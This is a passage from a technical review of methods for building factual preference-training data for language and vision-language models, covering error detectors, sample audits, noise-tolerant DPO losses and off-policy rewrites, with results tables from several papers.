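| One detector rejects it | 80% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Both detectors reject it | 64% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Either detector rejects it | 96% | 19% | 0.5% |

For training data, it is probably best to rewrite a sentence only when both detectors flag it, and to keep the rewrite only when both accept it. This discards more good rewrites, but a pipeline can usually generate more. AVES-DPO labels an item as an error only when two models agree, and the paper does not explain whether an ambiguous item blocks the final version. If it doesn't, the final check rejects a rewrite only when both models find an error, which is the weakest rule in the table.

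Real detectors miss some of the same errors, so adding a second one helps less than these figures suggest. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote of nine judgments, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single judgment. But on difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that repeated agreement by a trained judge does not establish that the judge is sound. A developer can establish that only by testing the judge on rewrites with known errors.

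### Looking for new numbers, dates and names

A simple program can list the numbers, dates and names in a rewrite and reject it if any are missing from the source. The Leiden researchers used this test as part of the gate in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The test takes almost no compute and does not share a language model's blind spots. But it compares characters rather than meanings, as three possible sentences about the Marrow Lane footbridge show.

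| Rewritten sentence | Result of the test | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The repairs cost £1.4 million." | Reject, because the figure is not in the passage | Reject |
| "Walkers regained the bridge in 2008." | Accept, because 2008 is in the passage | Reject |
| "The closure lasted about three years." | Reject, because "three" is not in the passage | Accept |

The test is good at catching facts that a rewriter adds from memory. It misses invented details that contain no number or name, such as a claim that engineers replaced the cables, and values that the rewriter has moved to the wrong place. It also rejects correct calculations. It therefore works best alongside a detector, with a person or a stronger model reviewing rejected sentences that are too valuable to lose.

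### Reading a sample

None of these automatic checks reveals how many errors it missed. People can estimate that number by reading a random sample of the accepted pairs. If a share $p$ of all pairs is bad, the chance of finding no bad pair among $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

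If readers check 300 pairs and find no errors, a developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in 100 pairs, the upper bound is about 3%, and with none in 30 it is about 10%. If the readers find three bad pairs among 300, the upper bound rises to about 2.6%.

Even a 1% rate would mean about 50 bad pairs among the 5,200 for AVES-DPO's smaller model and about 150 among RAG-HAT's rewrite pairs. The rule also assumes that readers notice every error, but later reviewers found errors in nearly two in five of the RAGTruth test answers that the original annotators had left unmarked. If readers catch only half of the bad pairs, the bound for a clean sample of 300 doubles to 2%. Errors are likely to be more common in pairs that needed retries, so it makes sense to sample those pairs separately.

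Nobody seems to have published an audit in which people read a random sample of a released set of rewritten preference pairs and counted the errors that rewriting introduced. The closest evidence on rewriting is the review of 30 FactCorrector examples, which came from supervised training data.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used a different kind of preference data: pairs of grammar corrections, including some rewrites. Four people reviewed 100 pairs that three language models had already labeled. Where the people reached a consensus, they agreed with 77.4% of the models' unanimous labels (31 pairs) and 57.9% of their split labels (19 pairs). These samples are small, and the labels judged the quality of the writing, not whether a source supported it.

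*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) distinguishes whether a procedure gives the same safety label again from whether the label is correct, two questions that are easy to confuse when re-checking labels. A human panel disagreed substantially with some of the model's judgments about prompts, even though the pipeline could reproduce the resulting labels. The panel did not assess the judgments about responses.

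### Swapping pairs that are in the wrong order

A pipeline can also label both answers in a finished pair and swap them if the chosen one is worse. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (January 2026) does this with a method called F-DPO. The researchers started with about 80,000 existing preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer 0 if it was factual and 1 if it contained any error or unverifiable statement. They also had a language model insert two or three errors into correct answers to create more rejected responses. After balancing the types of pair, they kept 45,000 pairs.

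| Chosen response | Rejected response | What F-DPO does | Pairs in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | Trains as usual | 15,000 |
| Factual | Contains errors | Trains with extra emphasis | 20,000 |
| Contains errors | Contains errors | Trains as usual | 10,000 |
| Contains errors | Factual | Swaps the two, then trains with extra emphasis | None after swapping |

The extra emphasis comes from a margin $\lambda$, which F-DPO subtracts inside the DPO loss when the labels differ:

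$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\lambda]\big)$$

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin shifts the value inside $\sigma$ by 10. At the first update, a pair with this margin has almost twice the gradient weight of an ordinary pair. The weight stays near its maximum until the difference between the two changes in log probability approaches 100, whereas in plain DPO it starts to fall immediately.

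The next table separates the effects of the swap and the margin. It shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | DPO with swapping | Margin without swapping | Full F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
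| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Swapping alone helped all five models, but the margin usually helped more. Plain DPO made four of the five less accurate than before training, which suggests the original pairs often favored the wrong answer. The researchers do not report how many pairs they swapped.

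These results depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which both labeled the training data and scored the trained models. A model could therefore have learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts along with what is true. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human judgments. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with fixed answers, provides more independent support. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO but fell to 47.2% with plain DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, error rates were already low for most models and changed by at most two percentage points. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

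Swapping the preferred and rejected answers could undo the damage from false alarms in a detect-then-rewrite pipeline, but the labeler would need the source passage. In F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini is given only the question and the answer, so it might approve a fact that is true but missing from the passage. If it accepts a faulty rewrite and rejects the correct original, the margin strengthens training on that pair.

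A single label for each answer also misses some rewriting errors. If the original contains one unsupported sentence and the rewrite contains three, both receive the label 1 and F-DPO leaves the pair unchanged. Removing all pairs in which both answers contained errors had mixed results. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's error rate from 0.8% to 2.4%, but two of the other four models in this test did better without those pairs.

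### Training losses that tolerate wrong pairs

Some bad pairs will get past every check. Noise-tolerant losses reduce their influence by assuming that a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is in the wrong order. Let $z = \beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]$, and let $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Reversing a pair changes the sign of $z$.

*Conservative DPO*, which *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes as a weighted sum of the losses for the two orders, is

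$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two answers widens, whereas this loss is smallest when $\sigma(z)=1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, it reaches that minimum when the difference in the answers' log-probability changes is about 22. A bad pair still pushes the model the wrong way, but only until the difference reaches that size.

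*Robust DPO* instead tries to cancel the effect of reversed pairs across the whole data set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, take a pair whose correct order gives the value $z$. It appears that way with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the robust loss over the two cases cancels the $\ell(-z)$ terms and leaves

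$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(z)=\ell(z)$$

On average, training then behaves as if every pair were in the right order. If half the pairs are reversed, the denominator is zero and the data contain no usable signal. The guide suggests that values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most human annotation noise.

Rewriting errors fit these assumptions poorly because the errors are not random. Suppose a rewriter usually replaces correct dates with vaguer wording but makes few other mistakes. The overall error rate might be 5%, while most pairs that involve dates are wrong. A loss with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 would still train the model to be vague about dates. In *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) criticize both conservative and robust DPO for applying one correction to every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss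 in which the probability of a reversed pair depends on the example. This could help if the estimated probability is higher for the kinds of rewrite that tend to go wrong.

Many faulty rewrites produce pairs that reversing would not fix. If the rewriter changes a wrong 2009 to an equally wrong 2010, neither order is right. If it corrects three sentences and spoils a fourth, the pair is in the right order overall, and reversing it would undo three corrections. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) comes closer to addressing this problem by training on separate scores for the segments of an answer and allowing for noise in those scores. A pipeline that checks individual sentences could supply such scores, but a detector that missed an error would probably give the bad sentence a good score.

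## Rewritten answers compared with the model's own text

An error-free rewrite can still teach a model very little. If the model would almost never have written the corrected answer, DPO may stop raising its probability long before it becomes likely. Such text is called *off-policy*, while text that the model would produce with reasonable probability is *on-policy*. When GPT-4 corrects a small model's answer, it tends to use its own wording as well as correct the facts, so part of the correction is usually off-policy.

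### Why training may stop too early

Yang and colleagues make this argument in support of their method, OPA-DPO. It rests on the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the size and direction of each update:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The final bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The $\sigma$ term is a weight that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends on how far the two probabilities have moved since training began, not on how likely the chosen response has become. Yang and colleagues argue that an off-policy response makes a large relative gain almost at once, so the weight drops towards zero while the response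 is still too unlikely for the model to generate.

The Marrow Lane footbridge shows when this is a problem. Suppose the model gives the wrong closing year, 2009, a probability of 99% and the right one, 2008, a probability of one in a million. One rewriter changes only the year. Another also replaces 50 other words with wording that the model finds unlikely. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training spreads its gains evenly over the changed words, the two cases could look like this:

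| What the rewriter changed | Gain per changed word, in log probability | Total gain | Weight compared with the first update | Odds of 2008 against 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 13.8 | 13.8 | 40% | About even |
| The year and 50 other words | 0.8 | 40.8 | 3% | About two in a million |

With the small edit, the correct year becomes as likely as the wrong one while the updates are still fairly strong. With the heavy rewrite, the updates have nearly vanished and the year's probability has hardly changed, because the model lowered the loss by adopting the new wording. Real training would not spread its gains evenly, but this could make the problem worse, because a rewriter's style recurs in every pair while each correct year or color appears in only a few.

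### Can such text "never" be learned?

Yang and colleagues go further and say that a model can "never" learn a strictly off-policy response. Their reasoning uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

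The objective from which DPO is derived subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward. If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's does not, the divergence goes to infinity, and no finite reward can offset it.

That is correct for a probability of exactly zero, but language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, a positive probability. In the footbridge example, raising the probability of 2008 from one in a million to 50% produces a divergence of about 6.2. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.62 units of reward, which is unlikely to prevent the change.

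Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *P²-DPO*, calling it "mathematically impossible" for DPO to teach responses that the reference model would never generate. They say the weight vanishes because the chosen response's reward, $\beta\Delta(y_w)$, becomes infinite as the reference probability approaches zero. But the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so both initially give the response the same probability, however small. The reward is then zero and the weight is 0.5. The updates fade only after the model has begun to learn the response.

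*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, from December 2025, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It assumes that DPO's ideal model can multiply each reference probability only by a limited factor, so a negligible probability stays negligible. But that factor is $\exp(r/\beta)$, and when $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward advantage of 1.38 multiplies an answer's odds by about a million.

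The same paper offers a proof that the model's most probable wrong word stays on top after off-policy training. The proof compares the wrong word with every correct word except the one whose probability training raises, so it doesn't rule out the correction itself overtaking the error, which is the outcome that matters. It also models only imitation of a chosen word and omits DPO's push against the rejected response.

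Yang and colleagues' definition of off-policy text also has a problem. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives the whole response a probability above some small threshold, but any long answer fails that test. A 200-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 70% has an overall probability of about $10^{-31}$, even though the model might naturally write it. Their experiments use the average log probability per token, which is a more sensible measure.

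So "never" is too strong. Some experiments support the weaker claim, which is plausible, that DPO learns unfamiliar wording slowly and may mostly learn style.

### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

OPA-DPO tries to make the corrections more probable under the model before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5 answers prompts about images. GPT-4V receives each answer with the image and an answer from an existing data set that approximates the ideal one. It scores every sentence, classifies the errors and revises the faulty sentences with as few changes as possible. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune LLaVA to imitate both the revisions and the data set's answers. They use the fine-tuned model as the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with both kinds of text labelled as preferred to LLaVA's original answer.

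The researchers checked how the training affected 200 heavily revised responses. The average log probabilities of these responses rose clearly when fine-tuning preceded DPO, but their distribution barely changed with DPO alone. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning caused most of the shift, as measured by KL divergence averaged over tokens. It moved the model 0.276 from its original state, while DPO moved it only 0.039 without fine-tuning and a further 0.025 after it.

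The KL penalty may not be the only reason DPO changed the model so little. The peak learning rate was also twenty times lower for DPO ($10^{-6}$) than for fine-tuning ($2\times10^{-5}$).

The next table separates the two steps for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 4,800 samples. It shows the share of responses with invented objects on two benchmarks, and how many of the image's objects the responses covered.

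| Training | AMBER: responses with invented objects | AMBER: coverage | Object HalBench: responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

DPO alone lowered the AMBER rate from 34.7% to 22.6%, and adding the fine-tuning step halved it to 11.6%. The first drop would be hard to explain if the model could learn nothing from off-policy pairs. The most likely explanation is that DPO also makes the rejected response less probable, and because that response is the model's own, the model can learn what to avoid even if it learns little about what to write instead.

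The table does not show whether fine-tuning helped by making the corrections on-policy, because fine-tuning alone removed about a third of the faulty responses. If each step had removed the same share of faulty responses as it did alone, the combination would have left 15.1% of responses faulty on AMBER and 11.6% on Object HalBench. The actual figures were 11.6% and 13.0%, so the steps worked better together than expected on AMBER and slightly worse on Object HalBench. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the combination beat this estimate on both benchmarks, with 12.8% against an expected 18.5% on AMBER and 16.3% against 20.1% on Object HalBench. This result is better evidence for Yang and colleagues' explanation, though a control in which LLaVA first imitated other accurate text would have tested it more directly.

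Coverage fell by almost four percentage points, probably because of DPO, since fine-tuning alone raised it slightly. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the trained model answered "yes" less often. Its precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang and colleagues describe the model as slightly conservative and acknowledge that it may omit ambiguous details.

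Fine-tuning on rewrites also removes some of DPO's protection against missed errors. If GPT-4V overlooks an unsupported sentence, fine-tuning has no rejected response to cancel that sentence's effect, so the model learns to imitate the error. GPT-4V can also add errors, as in an example from Yang and colleagues where its feedback about a living room contains invented details.

### Having the trained model write the correction

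Having the model correct its own answers also keeps the wording familiar. LLaVA-1.5 does this in AVES-DPO, the method from *Aligning with Your Own Voice*.

The researchers tested whether self-corrections are closer to the model's usual output. They took 200 faulty descriptions by the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and obtained two corrections of each, one from GPT-4V and one from LLaVA. Using LLaVA's probabilities, they subtracted the original description's average log probability per token from that of each correction. The differences were clearly negative for GPT-4V's corrections and clustered around zero for LLaVA's.

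Small differences in log-probability per token add up over a whole text. If a correction averages 0.3 nats per token below the original, each of its tokens is typically about 74% as likely, and a 100-token correction is about $10^{13}$ times less likely than an original of the same length. These numbers are illustrative, because the paper shows the distributions in a chart without exact values.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for an ordinary rewriter. The researchers had GPT-4V add detail to each description as well as correct it, so the rewritten versions contained new material in GPT-4V's style. A rewriter that changed only "black dog" to "brown dog" would leave almost all of LLaVA's wording intact.

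They also trained LLaVA on 5,200 pairs of each kind.

| Training data | Object HalBench: responses with invented objects | AMBER: responses with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4V's corrections | 38.4% | 31.7% |
| LLaVA's checked self-corrections | 12.2% | 12.6% |

The gap is large, but the two setups differed in more than the writer. GPT-4V apparently had to find the errors without the findings that LLaVA received, and the paper does not describe any final checks on GPT-4V's versions. GPT-4V also invented objects in 29.0% of its own descriptions on Object HalBench, and in 23.9% after correcting them with the findings. The chosen responses it wrote may therefore have contained more errors, which would weaken the training regardless of their style. A fair test would give both models the same findings and checks.

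Training on the model's own words can still harm its other abilities. With self-correction, coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, a much bigger loss than with OPA-DPO, despite the enrichment step. The 13-billion-parameter model fared worse. Its AMBER rate fell only from 31.0% to 17.6%, and its score on MME, a broad test of image understanding, dropped from 1,528 to 1,364. Much of that drop came from reading text in images, where the score fell from 132.5 to 72.5.

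The method did help with errors about relationships between objects, which many other methods neglect. Accuracy on AMBER's questions about these relationships rose from 58.5% to 66.6% for the smaller model and from 63.0% to 77.5% for the larger one.

### Restating or continuing a better answer

A stronger model's text may be unfamiliar, but it may also be better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measured this tradeoff with general instructions instead of questions about a source. They trained Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, with help from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, and compared four ways to produce the answers:

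- Gemma answers by itself.
- Qwen answers by itself.
- Gemma restates Qwen's complete answer in its own words.
- Qwen writes the first few tokens and Gemma continues from there.

For each prompt, they generated five answers and scored them with a reward model. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response.

One measure of how familiar an answer is to a model divides the model's probability for each token by the sum of its squared probabilities for all possible tokens at that position, then takes the geometric mean over the answer. The sum of squares is the average probability of a token that the model samples itself, so an answer the model sampled should score close to 1. For example, if the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the sum is 0.46. The most likely token then scores 1.30 and the least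 likely scores 0.22.

The table shows win rates on two sets of general prompts, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. WPO is a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs of answers that the model being trained is unlikely to generate.

| Source of the answers | Familiarity | Average reward | AlpacaEval, DPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | AlpacaEval, WPO | Arena-Hard, WPO |
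|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.91 | 0.147 | 68.4% | 56.8% | – | – |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.151 | 65.8% | 54.6% | – | – |
| Gemma restating Qwen | 0.68 | 0.151 | 68.4% | 56.9% | 75.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemma continuing Qwen's opening | 0.90 | 0.150 | 71.9% | 60.8% | 73.1% | 63.7% |

Under DPO, restating Qwen's answers did no better than using Gemma's own, although the reward model scored the restatements higher. Continuing from a short opening did best. Under WPO, restating led on AlpacaEval and continuation led on Arena-Hard, both by less than three points. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and Arena-Hard 500, so either lead could be due to chance. The harm from unfamiliar wording therefore seems to depend partly on the loss function.

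In this experiment, "rewriting" meant that the trained model paraphrased a better answer. Nobody flagged or corrected errors, so the results cannot show how well small factual edits would work. They do show that text can be off-policy even when the trained model wrote it. With Qwen's answer in the prompt, Gemma produced wording it would not normally have chosen, and the familiarity score fell to 0.68. The same may happen when a model corrects its own answer with a detector's findings in the prompt.

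Models do not always learn more from their own text, either. Wang and colleagues found that a version of Mistral-7B with little previous training on instructions learned more from Qwen's answers than from its own. They suggest that the better quality of Qwen's answers mattered more for such a model than their unfamiliar wording.

Continuation could also be adapted to correct unsupported claims. The trained model would write a new ending after the corrected fact, as in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. Most of the chosen response would then be text the model was already likely to produce, but the detector would still have to check the ending.

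### Choosing between sampled sentences

The simplest way to avoid a rewriter's style and its errors is to do without one. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, present a method called SENTINEL that builds pairs from sentences the model has sampled. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of an image description.
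2. A parser lists the objects that each candidate mentions.
3. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, the two programs that AVES-DPO also uses, search the image for those objects.
4. A candidate with an object that neither program finds becomes the rejected response. A candidate whose objects both programs find becomes the chosen response, preferably one that mentions something already in the description.
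5. The pipeline adds the chosen sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next one.

For a photograph of a brown dog on a bench, the rejected sentence might be "The dog is looking at a bicycle" and the preferred one "The dog is resting on the wooden bench". Both sentences follow the same earlier text, which cancels in the DPO loss, so training concentrates on the point where the model starts to go wrong. This matters because a model that has invented one object is more likely to invent others. The trained model's error rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.3% to 14.3% when Peng and colleagues built the earlier text from faulty sentences instead of sound ones.

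SENTINEL ignores objects on which the two programs disagree. Treating those objects as present raised the error rate from 4.3% to 10.3%, and treating them as invented raised it to 8.3%. Sampling removes the rewriter's errors but not the detector's.

With 8,600 pairs, SENTINEL reduced how often the smaller LLaVA's descriptions included invented objects, from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. It also worked on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose Object HalBench rate fell from 15.0% to 4.7% while its scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed.

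Peng and colleagues do not report coverage in their main results. The AVES-DPO researchers tested the released model and found that its coverage on AMBER had fallen from 50.5% to 43.7%. They also measured a hallucination rate of 12.6% on Object HalBench, three times the figure in the original paper. Results evidently depend heavily on test settings, so small differences between papers mean little.

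#### What happened when GPT-4 restyled the pairs

Peng and colleagues also tested unfamiliar wording directly. They told GPT-4 to rewrite both sentences in every pair in a different style, keeping all the details and adding nothing. They then trained the same model on the restyled pairs.

| Training data | Object HalBench: responses with invented objects | AMBER: F1 on yes-or-no questions | MM-Vet: general ability |
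|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 74.1 | 31.1 |
| The model's own sentences | 4.3% | 79.3 | 32.6 |
| The same sentences in GPT-4's style | 4.8% | 78.0 | 31.3 |

Peng and colleagues cite these results as evidence for using the model's own style. They found that restyling lowered the log probabilities of both sentences and left training with a higher final loss. But it had little effect on invented objects, since the difference between 4.3% and 4.8% on Object HalBench's 300 images amounts to one or two descriptions. Restyling also nearly eliminated the gain in general ability, which may matter more.

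This is hard to reconcile with the claim that off-policy text teaches almost nothing. But GPT-4 restyled both the chosen and rejected sentences, so the model could not lower the loss just by copying GPT-4's style. In many detect-then-rewrite pipelines, only the chosen response contains the rewriter's wording. The harm may come mainly from that mismatch, as it did when HA-DPO's unmatched pairs made models repeat themselves.

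#### Choosing between whole answers

The December 2025 study applies the same idea to complete answers. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier estimates the probability that each contains an error. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the chosen response and the one with the highest becomes the rejected response, if the two probabilities are on opposite sides of 50%. The classifier also receives a reference answer, which makes its task easier. It agreed with its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, on 90% of held-out examples, but DeepSeek-V3 had judged the answers from text and lists of objects without seeing the images.

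Training had two rounds. The first was off-policy and used reference answers as the chosen responses, mainly to teach the model to write more. The researchers then compared different data for the second round.

| Second round, 7-billion-parameter LLaVA | Object HalBench: responses with invented objects | MMHal-Bench: answers with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 48.7% | 50% |
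| Reference answer as the chosen response | 24.3% | 48% |
| Model's own answer as the chosen response | 13.7% | 34% |
| Own answers, without dropping any prompts | 19.0% | 65% |

The model's own answers did much better than reference answers. But reference answers are written independently of the model's response, and they share far less wording with the rejected response than a careful rewrite would. The result supports using text that is familiar to the model, but it doesn't show that rewrites are as bad as reference answers.

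The last row covers prompts where all five answers were sound or all five were faulty. The pipeline normally drops these prompts because any pair built from them would contain a faulty chosen response or a sound rejected one. Keeping them raised the MMHal-Bench rate to 65%, above the 61% measured before any training.

### When every sample contains the error

Dropping those prompts has a price. If each of $n$ samples has an independent probability $q$ of containing an error, the chance of getting at least one sound and one faulty answer is

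$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

If the model makes a mistake with probability $q$, the chance that five samples include both an answer with the mistake and one without it is 94% when $q$ is 50%, but 23% when $q$ is 95% and 5% when $q$ is 99%. Sampling therefore yields the fewest pairs for the mistakes the model makes most consistently, such as putting a person in every street scene. In the December 2025 study, the data nearly doubled without the filter, so the filter must have removed almost half of the prompts. This suggests that the model's errors cluster heavily on certain prompts.

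When the model never samples a correct answer, a rewriter can still supply one, but the off-policy argument is also strongest in these cases. If the model never describes a street as empty, a sentence that does so is unlikely under the model. The best remedy is probably to change as few words as possible, so that the correction is the only part of the answer that the model is unlikely to generate.

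Corrections can also be more efficient. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on 1,400 human-corrected samples from *RLHF-V* had a hallucination rate of 12.2% on Object HalBench, while one trained on 2,000 SENTINEL pairs, which are built from sampled sentences, had a rate of 39.0%. However, each *RLHF-V* answer contained two or three corrections, while each SENTINEL pair covered only one sentence. SENTINEL overtook the human corrections only with more data, which is easy to produce by sampling.

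The rewritten responses in Xiao and colleagues' pipeline may have been close to the trained model's own text, although Yang and colleagues class the data as off-policy because the chosen responses are revisions. The rewriter may have been LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same model that Xiao and colleagues trained. If so, the detector supplied the facts and the trained model supplied most of the words, much as in AVES-DPO, which may explain why the pipeline worked well without a fine-tuning step. The other possible rewriter, LLaVA-1.6-34B, may also have had a fairly similar style.

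Familiar wording is not enough, however. The rewrites made without the detector's findings were presumably just as familiar, but training on them barely helped.

The different methods also end with surprisingly similar results. The next table covers the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. The SENTINEL figures come from tests in the AVES-DPO paper.

| Method | Source of the chosen responses | Responses with invented objects, before and after | Coverage, before and after |
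|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | A LLaVA model, rewriting with a detector's findings | 36.4% → 13.4% | 51.0% → 47.3% |
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V's revisions and reference answers, after fine-tuning on both | 31.8% → 12.8% | 51.9% → 48.3% |
| AVES-DPO | The trained model, correcting itself | 31.0% → 17.6% | 51.3% → 40.4% |
| SENTINEL | The trained model's sampled sentences | 31.0% → 13.2% | 51.3% → 45.3% |
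| December 2025 classifier study | The trained model's sampled answers, after a round with reference answers | 31.8% → 12.8% | 51.9% → 47.9% |

Four of the five methods finished between 12.8% and 13.4%, although they obtained their chosen responses in very different ways. AVES-DPO, which used the trained model's own corrections, was the only one outside that range. The methods also differ in their prompts, losses and amounts of data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the chosen responses. But it doesn't show that sampled text has a decisive advantage over rewrites that the model has had some chance to absorb.

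A pipeline could also use both sources, sampling several answers first and calling a rewriter only when none is sound. Peng and colleagues tried a simpler mixture, adding 6,000 of SENTINEL's sampled pairs to HA-DPO's GPT-4 rewrites. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 37.0% with the rewrites alone and 8.0% with the mixture. SENTINEL's full set of 8,600 sampled pairs had a lower rate, 4.3%, but the mixture scored slightly higher on MM-Vet (33.5 against 32.6).
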